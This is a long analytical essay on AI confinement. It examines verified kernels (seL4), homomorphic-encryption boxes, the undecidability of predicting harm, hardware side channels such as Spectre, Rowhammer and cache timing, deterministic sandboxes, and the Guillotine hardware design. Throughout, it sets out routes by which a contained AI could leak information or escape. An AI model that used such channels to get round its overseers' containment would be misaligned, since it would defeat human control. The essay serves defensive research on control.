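Suppose the two users now share a quota, so the machine refuses any command that would raise p + f above 10. If the program sets p to 10 and the firm then tries to add 1, the machine refuses and the firm still sees 0. Without the program's command the firm would have seen 1, and the difference carries one bit. This is a small version of the disk-quota channel that Millen's proof missed. Here the proof fails because the states with p = 0 and p = 10 look the same to the firm only until it tries to add 1. Anyone who attempts the proof therefore finds the channel, even if they had never thought of the quota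 as one.

The formula has no term for the attacker's intelligence, because "every sequence w" already includes whichever sequence a superintelligence would choose. But somebody still has to decide what the function "see" includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it contains all the information users get from the system, and add that people can presumably learn things in other ways, which they do not try to describe. If the firm can hear the disk and the formal model leaves out the noise, the proof doesn't cover what the firm could learn from the noise.

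Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved such a property, a variant of noninterference, for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is a small operating-system core, and this one does the job of Lampson's supervisor. It divides the machine into sealed compartments called partitions. The attacker in their model controls all the software outside the kernel, with every program working together to break the policy. It knows the code and configuration of the whole system, though not the private contents of other partitions, and may run any instructions and make any request of the kernel. A superintelligence confined to software would have no moves that this attacker lacks.

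The proof builds on earlier work by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009), who showed that the C code always behaves according to an abstract specification. Murray and colleagues proved that the specification does not leak, in a form that carries over to any code that correctly implements it. A computer checked every step of their proof. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years, and the information-flow proof took roughly another 51 person-months. The property they proved is slightly weaker than the one in the toy example because it allows every program access to the fixed timetable on which partitions take turns. A program can therefore detect that another partition has run, but not what that partition contains.

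The seL4 proof largely answers Lampson's doubt that anyone could rigorously identify every storage channel. It exposed a channel that people who had worked on the kernel for years had not considered. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so when a program drops a reference, the kernel's response depends on whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues closed the channel by requiring each shared object to have a spare reference that no program can reach, so that no program can drop the last one.

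In their proof, Murray and colleagues assume that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume that the machine has a single processor, that its devices cannot access memory directly, and that only the timer may interrupt a running program. The proof does not cover timing channels. For example, a program can overrun its turn by making a request just before the turn ends, and programs that share a memory cache can affect one another's speed. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate such channels on modern commodity hardware, only slow them down. The strongest proof of this kind therefore does not cover the leak through system load, which Lipner found expensive to close.

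Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's compiled binary matches its C code, so users need not trust the compiler. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced a completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. But according to the Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the verification doesn't cover start-up or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory in any version.

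This is far from the racks of linked graphics processors on which developers run large AI systems. A verified kernel might more realistically run on a small machine that guards the only cable out of the room. The proof would still cover only the kernel. Anjana Rajan warned in her keynote abstract (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026) that every component can behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable. An AI that can't find a flaw in the proof can still look for hardware that violates the proof's assumptions.

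### Guarantees against limited computing power

Encryption might close some of the physical channels that a kernel proof leaves open. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposes running a dangerous AI in encrypted form, so that the computer never handles anything intelligible. His proposal relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them.

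The one-time pad from RAND's example can do part of this. Suppose someone wants a computer to add the bits 1 and 0 without learning either. She hides each by adding a key bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If both keys are 1, the hidden bits are 0 and 1. The computer adds them and returns 1. She removes the keys by adding both to the result, which leaves 1, the correct answer. A fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply hidden bits, and addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown how to build one, assuming that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions) is too hard to solve in practice.

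Christiano's box works as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code and all the data it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the computer that runs it.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI. Every intermediate step and the final answer stay encrypted.
3. A checking program, also working on encrypted data, tests whether the answer meets a standard that the operators fixed in advance. The operators decrypt only the verdict, a single bit.
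4. If the answer passes, they can use it. If not, they decrypt nothing else.

In his main example, the answer is the code of a new, provably friendly AI. The operators run this code in encrypted form too, and decrypt only its output. He suggests using the same box for problems with one checkable solution.

The box deals with covert channels without anyone listing them. The processor still gives off heat and radio waves, but these depend on encrypted values, and no feasible test can reveal whether those values belong to a superintelligence or to a harmless program of the same length. If the AI could cause a detectable effect outside the box, someone could use that effect to tell the two apart, which would break the encryption. This is close to Lampson's masking, because the program no longer determines what goes into the covert channels.

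All of this depends on the lattice problem being hard. Raw speed would not help an attacker much. If the best way to find a key is to try all 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, a computer testing a trillion a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years, and one a million times faster would still need ten trillion years. A better algorithm could help far more. If it needed only 2<sup>64</sup> steps, the square root of the original number, the slower computer would finish in about seven months.

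A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding algorithms, but it could not find a fast method for a problem that has none. Nobody has proved that the problems behind this kind of encryption are hard. People believe they are mainly because capable researchers have looked for fast methods without success. Lampson's list of channels rests on similar evidence, which is weakest against an attacker who can think of things that people cannot. Christiano himself described the assumptions behind the schemes of the time as new, and the schemes as very inefficient.

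A fast method would not free the AI by itself. The AI works with its own data as if they were unencrypted and does not see the encrypted values that the hardware handles, so it would probably need some information about those values or the keys before it could use the method. Christiano worries that a powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the secret key from the faint radiation given off by equipment that uses it. He suggests doing the calculations that involve the key on a quantum computer, or splitting up the key so that no one can recover it without interacting with the pieces. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a forum post from December 2023, pursues a version that would need no hardness assumption, which would make the guarantee universal. The schemes it considers work only on quantum computers.

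In the comments on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky objected to the plan for using the box, not to the encryption. He thought it very unlikely that people could verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but not build a friendly one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the AI could supply the proof. But he agreed that the weak point was "the friendliness test, not the quarantine". If that is right, a superintelligence would do better to try to defeat the test than to solve the lattice problem.

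### Guarantees that last until someone finds a flaw

Most software used for containment has neither a proof nor a hardness assumption behind it. Its makers have fixed the flaws they know about and hope the rest are hard to find. Murray and colleagues describe mainstream operating systems as "riddled with security problems" and note that hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, have had critical vulnerabilities too. Klein and colleagues (2009) call complete formal verification the only known way to guarantee that a system has no programming errors.

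An ordinary sandbox could, by luck or great care, have no exploitable flaws. It would then contain a superintelligence as well as a verified sandbox would, but the people relying on it would have no way of knowing this.

Intelligence matters most for provisional guarantees, because an attacker breaks them by searching for a way through. Suppose a container has three layers, and a team of experts would need a year to get through each. The container would hold against the team for three years, but an AI that searches a hundred times faster would get out in 11 days. A fourth layer would delay it by less than four more days, although alarms between the layers might still give the defenders time to shut it down.

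Defenders can also use powerful tools to search, but they have to close every route, while an attacker needs only one. Release 17.0.0 of the seL4 kernel, for example, followed an audit of code that the kernel's proofs do not cover, and it fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, for reporting a number of the issues, but did not say whether an AI had found them. The auditors were looking outside the proofs, so it is not surprising that the problems were there, but an attacker would have reason to look there too.

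### Predicting harm and enforcing a boundary

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the limits of computing make total containment impossible in principle. Their result seems to rule out every kind of guarantee. If it holds for confinement in Lampson's sense, there is no point in asking which guarantees survive a clever attacker.

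Their argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a procedure Harm(R, D), which is supposed to decide whether running a program R on data D will harm humans. They show that it cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives a correct answer after a finite time.
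2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation and by itself harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out some action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

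The proof is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

Much depends on how they define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Their controller has to let every harmless program run, so it has to identify which ones are harmless. Lampson's supervisor doesn't have to, because confinement is allowed to stop harmless programs too.

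A supervisor can stop HaltHarm from doing harm without predicting whether T will halt. If HaltHarm runs in a box where every action on the outside world requires a request to the supervisor, the supervisor can refuse all such requests. If T halts, however long that takes, HaltHarm asks to carry out its harmful action and the supervisor refuses. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on such a boundary in their own proof, where they assume that T is harmless because it is isolated from the outside world.

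Their 2021 paper begins with an imagined perfect container in which experts test a superintelligence, and asks whether they could verify that it is safe to release. The earlier version by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, asked instead whether perfectly reliable control strategies could guarantee containment. The title fits that version better, but both versions use the same theorem, which is about prediction.

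The theorem also covers all programs at once, so it need not rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, we can tell without a general procedure that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will not, by its calculation, do anything else. The same is true of kernels. A kernel that runs T and then passes one partition's secrets to another leaks only if T halts, so by the same argument no procedure can decide for every kernel whether it leaks. But Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 does not leak through the channels in their model. They could do this because seL4 is a single kernel, and its designers had built it with verification in mind.

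Confinement requires only the kernel to be well behaved, whatever program runs inside it. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can judge every program correctly, but this does not rule out a kernel that confines every program, which is what an engineer needs.

They anticipate part of this reply, saying that the halting problem leaves some programs predictable and that people use smartphones every day without formal proof that an app will not start a nuclear war. They also acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think such restrictions are no use for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. People would want it to work on epidemics and poverty, which a program simple enough to verify could not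 do.

This is a good argument against expecting to verify the AI itself. The general-purpose language matters less than they suggest, since seL4 is written in one, but the size of the program and the openness of its input matter a great deal. They illustrate the point with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many marks as possible on a tape before halting. The best five-state machine they cite runs for 47,176,870 steps, and at the time nobody had been able to prove that about 40 others of that size never stop. Each such case may have an answer, but the methods needed to find it grow more complex without limit as the machines get larger, and an AI has far more than five states.

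It also doesn't help much that real computers, unlike Turing's idealised ones, have limited memory. A program with 1,000 bits of memory and no further input must either stop within 2<sup>1000</sup> steps or repeat itself for ever. In principle someone could wait to see which happens, but 2<sup>1000</sup> is a 302-digit number, which is too many steps to run in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate methods might predict harm with an error rate that is very small but never zero. That would be good enough for ordinary software. A low average error rate is less reassuring against a superintelligence, which might look for exactly the answers on which the check fails. A filter that misjudges one in a million randomly chosen answers could misjudge every answer that a clever enough AI chooses to send. The attacker's intelligence therefore matters a great deal here, even if the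 confinement is otherwise perfect.

*On Controllability of AI* puts the burden of proof on those who believe people can control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that they can, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He also borrows Yudkowsky's observation that "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". The theorem about harm proves impossibility in the first sense, but it addresses a different question from Lampson's. The belief that a superintelligence would escape from any box people could actually build relies on the second sense. That belief may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the undecidability of the halting problem.

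Prediction becomes unavoidable once the operators want to use the AI's output. Rushby extends noninterference to systems in which information may pass from one part to another only through a third. In his example, message bodies can reach a network only through an encryption device, while headers take a separate bypass. A proof can establish that there is no other route, but he notes that specifying what the device and the bypass must do is a separate problem. The same is true of an AI whose answers all go through a reviewer. A verified kernel could ensure that nothing gets around the reviewer, however intelligent the AI is. The reviewer would still have to decide which answers are harmless, and no procedure can do that correctly in every case.

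## How well the host machine is known

Lampson's rules require somebody to know every way one program on the machine can affect another. Nobody had that knowledge in 1973, and Millen missed the disk-quota channel even with a formal proof.

Lampson's host machine was easier to know than a modern one. His covert channels run through processor time, disk traffic and memory fetched from disk, all of which the supervisor allocates. A modern processor also keeps copies of recently used data, records of how past decisions in a program turned out, and other internal state. Every program changes this state as it runs, and the operating system often cannot divide it between them.

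Programmers know a processor through its instruction set, which specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Manufacturers leave the rest unspecified so that the same program can run on many different chips and engineers can make the chips faster, as Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. A security engineer can therefore read every line of the operating system and still not know everything the hardware does when running it.

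### Processors that guess

A processor is much faster than main memory, so it can lose several hundred cycles waiting for a value that determines its next step. To avoid the wait, it saves a checkpoint, predicts which way the program will go and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and returns to the checkpoint; otherwise, it has saved the time.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor does not undo all the effects of a wrong guess. Engineers had assumed that it did, and that wrong guesses were therefore harmless. Suppose a trusted program holds the translator's income, and checks that each request is for a part of a table that the requester may see. An attacker makes many proper requests, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then makes an improper one. The processor guesses that this check will succeed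 too, reads the forbidden figure and uses it to choose which other item to fetch from memory. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the fetched item stays in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. By timing how quickly various items load, the attacker can tell which one the processor fetched, and so work out the figure.

Every instruction in this example gives the result the instruction set specifies. The income would leak even if there were a correct proof that the trusted program never reveals it, because the proof's model doesn't include a cache.

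Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a test program in this way. They also wrote JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages, that read data belonging to the browser running it. The attack worked on chips from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. The browser test most resembles AI confinement, because the attacker was the program inside the sandbox and it obtained information from outside. Under Yampolskiy's two-way definition, Spectre therefore counts against AI confinement even if the AI never manages to send anything out.

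### Memory that changes when its neighbours are used

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells laid out in rows. If a program uses one row often enough in a short time, it disturbs the rows on either side and flips some of their bits. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change the contents of neighbouring rows while accessing only a row it has permission to use.

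Nearly every argument about software assumes that a stored value stays the same until a program changes it. The seL4 proof does too, because it assumes the hardware is correct. The supervisor's record of who may do what is also stored in memory, and a flipped bit there could do particular damage.

Protection against Rowhammer can create a new leak. Some newer memory chips count how often programs use each row and raise an alert when a count gets too high, so that the machine can refresh the rows at risk. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) reports that, under the current specification, this refresh blocks a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. A program can detect the delay and infer what another program is doing, even if each has its own section of memory. The paper proposes a defence that it claims does close the leak. The leak is similar to Lampson's example of system load, but it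 comes from a safety feature in a memory chip, which he could not have listed.

### Protecting time

Operating systems have long kept programs out of one another's memory. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) argues that they should also stop one program from affecting how fast another runs. The paper starts from Lampson's confinement problem and assumes that the attacker is a program that deliberately leaks the data it is processing.

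A leak through the cache works in three steps. The receiving program fills the cache with its own data. The sending program pushes some of that data out. The receiver then reads its data again and times each read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used, and the sender can choose those parts to encode a message.

The operating system can prevent this by dividing the cache between the programs or by clearing it each time one program gives way to another. Clearing is the only option for the small caches inside a processor core. The larger shared caches take too long to clear, so Ge and colleagues divide them by a technique called page colouring. A given page of memory can occupy only certain places in the cache, and pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". For a cache of S bytes, in which each item has w possible places, and pages of P bytes, the number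 of colours is

S / (w × P).

A cache of 1,048,576 bytes with 16 places per item and pages of 4,096 bytes has 16 colours. The operating system could give eight to the tax program and eight to the firm, so neither could push the other's data out of the cache.

Ge and colleagues set five requirements:

1. The operating system clears the state inside a core whenever it switches between programs that must not communicate.
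2. Each program gets its own copy of the kernel, because even shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache.
3. Access to the few kernel data that programs still share follows a predictable pattern.
4. Every clearing takes the same length of time. Otherwise the time would reveal how much the last program had changed. If clearing takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, the system always waits for 50.
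5. A device working for one program does not interrupt another.

They built this into an experimental version of seL4, where it was largely effective and added little overhead. But the Intel and Arm processors they tested contained some state that no instruction could clear. *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that develops the technique, therefore calls complete protection "not possible on present hardware".

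Researchers at ETH Zürich responded by adding an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction clears all the hidden state in the core and then waits until a fixed time has passed. Buckley and colleagues report that it stopped every known timing channel on that processor and enlarged the chip design by only 0.4 per cent.

Buckley and colleagues also found a way to reason about hardware whose inner workings they do not know. An exact proof would have to follow the order in which the processor uses memory, and manufacturers do not disclose enough to predict it. Their proof instead uses a set of addresses that includes every one the program might touch. It shows that, if this set stays inside the program's own partition, no sequence of accesses within it can affect anyone else. The hardware must meet a few requirements for dividing and clearing its state, but otherwise the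 processor may do anything. This improves on Lampson's position, because the defender no longer needs a complete list of what happens inside the machine.

The work is unfinished. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that Cheshire, a RISC-V research platform, now has all the features that earlier processors lacked. At the September 2026 seL4 Summit in Vancouver, Sison described a change of plan. His slides, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), report that the original approach left more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs, besides those the team had already repaired. The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The proof for the kernel's abstract model is still in progress, and the proof for its C code depends on it.

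Even a one-way connection is difficult to achieve. Suppose the translator may read messages from the firm but must send nothing back. If the two share a piece of memory, her reading alone changes the cache, and the firm can detect the change. In tests that Sison describes, copying each message between separate pieces of memory closed this return channel but increased the work needed for each page by about 19 to 34 per cent.

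This work covers only part of what an AI's host would need. Buckley and colleagues assume a single processor core and leave out heat, power use and radio emissions. Ge and colleagues leave out the shared connection between cores and memory, which they think is probably impossible to protect on current hardware. Time protection, like the seL4 proof, therefore suits a small gateway computer better than the machines that run a large AI.

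### Circuits that used unforeseen physics

Hardware engineers could explain Spectre and Rowhammer once somebody had found them. Some writers on AI fear effects that nobody could have anticipated. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI might make a processor trigger unknown corner cases in physics, or use ordinary components as a radio. They consider ordinary bugs in sandboxing software more pressing. The usual evidence for the speculation is two experiments in which researchers evolved electronic circuits.

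In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, tried to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange, and gave the circuit 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. The computer started with random arrangements, tested each one on the real chip, kept the best and varied them. After a few thousand generations it had a circuit that worked. Some of the cells were not connected to the output, even through other cells, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the chip. The circuit apparently depended on physical properties of the particular cells on which it had evolved.

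Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger result in 2002. They wanted a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation by itself. Some of the circuits that scored well generated no signal of their own but picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although Bird and Layzell had not supplied parts for a radio.

The experiments make it hard to argue that a system can exploit only the physics its designers had in mind, because a blind search with no understanding of electronics twice exploited other effects. They are much weaker evidence about a program inside a computer. Evolution could rewire the components and use every voltage between on and off, while a program can only control which instructions run, on a chip whose clock and voltage levels are designed to keep such effects from mattering. Rowhammer shows that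 this protection can fail, but it required a specific weakness in the memory.

The computer also scored the evolving circuits on the physical hardware after every test, so the scores reflected any benefit from an aerial. If it had instead scored a perfect simulation of the intended components, there would have been no radio waves to pick up. An AI trying to exploit unknown physics needs similar feedback on how its actions affect the machine.

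### Keeping information in and keeping it out

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, argued in 2022 that security engineers should treat information leaving a computer differently from information entering it. They often say that side channels are inevitable, and he agrees when the information is leaving. Every operation affects timing, heat, sound and magnetic fields, and an outside observer may use any instrument to measure them. Distance reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

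A program that wants to learn about the outside has no such instruments. Suppose the program is a deterministic function, meaning that its input settles every step of the calculation. Let state(x, e) be everything the program has stored at a given step, when it runs on input x in surroundings e. If the computer works correctly, then

state(x, e) = state(x, e′) for any two surroundings e and e′.

The program's contents will be the same whether it runs in a laboratory in Leeds or a data centre in Texas, on a hot day or a cold one. Nothing it does can depend on these differences, so it cannot detect them, however intelligent it is. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference condition keeps the program from affecting what the firm sees, and davidad's condition reverses this by keeping the outside world from affecting what the program sees.

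The forum post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, which builds on Davidad's argument, gives two conditions for using it. Developers must remove every source of nondeterminism, including clocks, network access and randomness. They must also restrict the training data to inputs that would be "just as likely" in a very different universe. Davidad's example is a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms follow Bohr's early model. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself would qualify, because the rules of Go do not depend on chemistry. An AI trained only on these games could become superhuman at Go without learning any virology.

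He does not claim that such an AI would be safe to listen to. He accepts that its output could affect people in ways that are hard to avoid or even notice.

The first condition is demanding but has precedents. Many computers on a blockchain run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and must all reach identical results, so engineers have built systems that remove nondeterminism. AI developers would have to do the same for graphics processors and for the order in which thousands of them exchange results. Davidad thinks they could do so with no noticeable loss of performance compared with current good practice. Ge and colleagues call a related measure, denying programs access to real time, infeasible "except in extremely constrained scenarios". But they have general-purpose systems in mind, and a training run with no network and no users may be constrained enough.

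### When the computer makes a mistake

The argument depends on the computer working correctly, and no computer always does. A commenter on davidad's post pointed out that cosmic rays flip bits in memory and that software can observe this. Davidad answered with figures from a study of high-performance computers, which found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. He put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at one to three million device-hours. The expected number of faults during training is therefore between

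(0.2 / 1,000,000,000) × 1,000,000 = 0.0002

and

(20 / 1,000,000,000) × 3,000,000 = 0.06.

Even at the higher figure, the chance of no fault is about 94 per cent. If one did occur, the program could learn almost nothing from it, because where a cosmic ray strikes has nothing to do with human psychology or viruses.

The estimate is rough. If the study counted individual memory chips and each processor in the training run had eight of them, the range would be 0.0016 to 0.48. A training run a thousand times longer would raise davidad's own figures to between 0.2 and 60. His better argument is that the faults carry no useful information, because it does not depend on the number of faults.

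But it applies only to accidental faults. Another commenter raised Spectre, which lets a program inside a sandbox read data outside it. Davidad replied that such attacks need a way to measure time, and that a fully deterministic sandbox would not provide one. The commenter answered that any remaining nondeterminism might serve as a crude clock, and suggested Rowhammer as an example. Whether a bit flips depends on how fast the program uses the neighbouring row, so the number of attempts before a flip might reveal how long some other operation took. He did not claim that this would work, but he could not rule out something like it.

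The most serious objection to davidad's argument is that a program that causes its own memory faults may see far more than 0.06 of them, in a pattern that depends on the machine. The forum post that builds on davidad gives the AI "0 probability" of learning anything through side channels, on the ground that the remaining errors are random and nobody can learn from randomness. But faults caused by Rowhammer are not random in that sense. Davidad was more careful than the post, accepting that engineering is never perfect but doubting that real attacks would break the kind of deterministic execution that smart contracts use.

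The commenter also called the argument somewhat circular, because information can get in only through nondeterminism, so removing all nondeterminism keeps it out by definition. That is fair, but engineers can test for nondeterminism by running the same calculation on two different makes of computer, comparing the full contents of memory at intervals and stopping at the first difference. This would reveal any outside influence that changed the program's state on one machine and not the other. The test doubles the computing required, and it would miss a flaw that affected both machines in the same way. No comparable test exists for information going out, because nobody can check a machine's emissions against a list of every signal an observer might detect.

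### Clues in the arithmetic

Even a deterministic program can learn something about its host from how the host does arithmetic. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A program that has the numbers can infer the order from the total. Similarly, the total of a long list can reveal that eight processor cores each added part of it.

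This is consistent with davidad's argument, because the rounding rules are part of the function the developers chose to compute, and the program learns them from what it has been given. But people chose those rules with particular machines in mind, so the rules carry information about both. Commenters listed other clues, such as how many bits a number has and how the machine represents very small values.

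Davidad replied that computer makers anywhere might naturally make many of these choices. He expected at least 10 per cent of alien computers to handle very small numbers as ours do. On that estimate, observing how our computers handle them would give the program at most log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. He agreed that developers should filter out one kind of special value whose details vary between manufacturers.

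Small amounts of information add up, and twenty bits are enough to pick out one machine design from about a million equally likely ones. One commenter admitted, though, that nobody knows how many bits an AI would need. Even if it knew the design, it would still have to find a flaw in it and a way to use that flaw to get out.

### Data that make the AI useful

The condition on training data is much harder to meet. The forum post says that developers could box an AI in this way "with no performance penalty". A commenter objected that an AI asked to design faster processors would need to know how factories make them, what tools are available and how to discuss the requirements in English. None of that would be the same in a universe of silicon octopuses. At best, developers could separate a few narrow mathematical problems from the rest. The original poster conceded that this might be a big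 concern but thought it worth finding out how much a boxed AI could do.

The post combined two drawbacks that davidad kept separate. His remark about performance concerned making the calculation deterministic, and his claim about what an AI could not learn applied only to AIs built for a specific task. A general assistant fails the condition on data from the start, because the training data of a language model trained on internet text includes descriptions of processors, operating systems and Rowhammer. Sealing its machine against side channels would keep it from learning the temperature of the room, but would not remove the published literature on how to attack the machine from its training data.

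Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that far less data might be enough. In the story, people in a world with many more geniuses than ours see the stars flicker in a code, which carries a series of pictures, years apart, from a larger universe that is simulating theirs. Time passes much faster for them than for the beings outside, so they can study each picture at length. They work out the physics of the larger universe and use it to escape before the beings outside realise what is happening. The simulated people stand for a superintelligent AI, and the slow beings outside stand for us. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

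The quantities support his view to some extent. One uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains 7,372,800 bits, while 20 bits might be enough to identify a processor. If developers let in even one photograph, they have probably revealed more information than years of rounding errors would.

However, most of those bits are repetitive or irrelevant, and even a very intelligent system cannot learn a fact from data that do not depend on it. Three frames of a falling apple are consistent with Newton's theory, Einstein's and many others, and Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would be considering Einstein's among them. Testing them would take more observations or an experiment. The people in his story keep receiving pictures, and in the end they can act on the larger universe. An AI that computes a deterministic function of Go positions can neither get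 more observations nor act on the outside world until somebody reads its output.

The story and davidad's argument are therefore compatible. Davidad shows that developers could in principle control exactly what goes into the machine, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that any useful input will reveal more than the developers intended.

### Separate hardware for the AI and its supervisor

*Guillotine* (2025), by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, proposes hardware for AI systems that are meant to be useful. The attacker in its threat model is a finished AI model that answers requests, looks things up in databases and may control industrial equipment. The model may try to escape, either by accident or out of malice. Mickens and colleagues consider it critical to stop the model from examining its sandbox to learn how to get out. They also want to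 stop it from rewriting itself to become more intelligent. Because the model receives live data from outside, davidad's guarantee is unavailable.

On an ordinary computer, a virtual machine and the hypervisor that supervises it take turns on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in the same caches, which makes attacks like Spectre possible between them. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores, caches and memory. The model's cores have no wires leading to the hypervisor's memory, so the model has no access rules to get round there. The hypervisor has a private connection to the model's hardware, which lets it pause the model, read or change its memory, clear the hidden state in its cores and cut their power. The hypervisor also locks the model's program code so that the model cannot alter or add to it.

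The two sides still have to meet somewhere if the model is to do anything. When it wants to use a network or a disk, the process is as follows:

1. The model writes its request in a small region of memory that both sides can reach, and sends a signal to one of the hypervisor's cores.
2. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself.
3. The hypervisor puts the result in the shared region and signals back.

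The hardware limits how often the model can send signals, so that it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

This removes most of the shared state that time protection tries to divide or clear, without requiring anyone to know exactly how the processor behaves. A much smaller leak remains, because the model can still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer and may learn from this how busy the hypervisor is or how closely it is checking a request. A fixed response time would hide this, but every request would then take as long as the slowest one.

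Graphics processors are a bigger difficulty. They do most of the computation for a large model, and in Guillotine the model can reach them only through the hypervisor. The hypervisor's side must therefore include their driver software, which Babcock and colleagues singled out as complicated and full of potential weaknesses. Mickens and colleagues also want the hypervisor to be simple enough to verify formally, and it is not obvious that this is possible with the driver software included.

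Guillotine proposes hiding the sandbox's design from the model, but the design may not stay secret. The paper also proposes that governments set formal specifications for such machines and require dangerous models to run on them. If those specifications are public, they could end up in a model's training data. The seL4 proof avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows the kernel's code. Guillotine would be more convincing if it made the same assumption and treated secrecy as an extra safeguard.

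Guillotine is a design that Mickens and colleagues have not yet built. They expect it to make models more expensive to run, but without a working version they cannot say how much slower a model would be if every exchange with a graphics processor had to pass through the hypervisor.

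## Who receives what the program sends

An open channel does no harm unless a person or another program receives what is sent through it. In all seven of Lampson's leaks, the receiver is the program's owner. The tax firm wrote the program, so it knows which files to watch, when to watch them, and how to convert the sequence of open and closed files back into a sum of money.

The same signals are useless without the firm to receive them. Suppose the tax program still alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a student elsewhere on the machine finds that his job took 41 seconds instead of 40. He doesn't know that the extra second stands for a 1, or that a 1 stands for foreign income, and he has no reason to look for a message. The codes that Lampson expected to overcome the noise work only if the receiver knows them.

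A confined AI may have no such partner, and if so its developers can worry less about a good part of the covert-channel literature.

### Sender and receiver in the classical theory

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe the usual way to exploit a covert channel on a multilevel system, a machine that holds data at several levels of secrecy for users with different clearances. A malicious user with a low clearance plants two Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden purpose. One runs at a high level, where it can read the secret data, and signals through the covert channel. The other runs at the user's own level and rebuilds the data from the signals. The user doesn't need the second program if the signals are plain enough to read directly.

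Receiving a message can take a lot of work. In one of their examples, a channel delivers a bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the Trojan horse keeps sending the answer to a single yes-or-no question and the user goes with the majority, the user needs about 19 bits, or some five hours, to be 99 per cent confident of the answer. Throughout, the user has to know which question the Trojan horse is answering and that it is sending the same answer each time.

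Proctor and Neumann object even to slow covert channels, because a low rate only delays the leak. They criticise the Orange Book, the American defence department's security standard of the time, for suggesting that channels below one bit a second are acceptable in most settings. Yet they would tolerate almost any covert channel at a site with no malicious users or no Trojan horses, since nobody would exploit it. For example, where every user has clearance for everything, a spy can read the files without using a covert channel.

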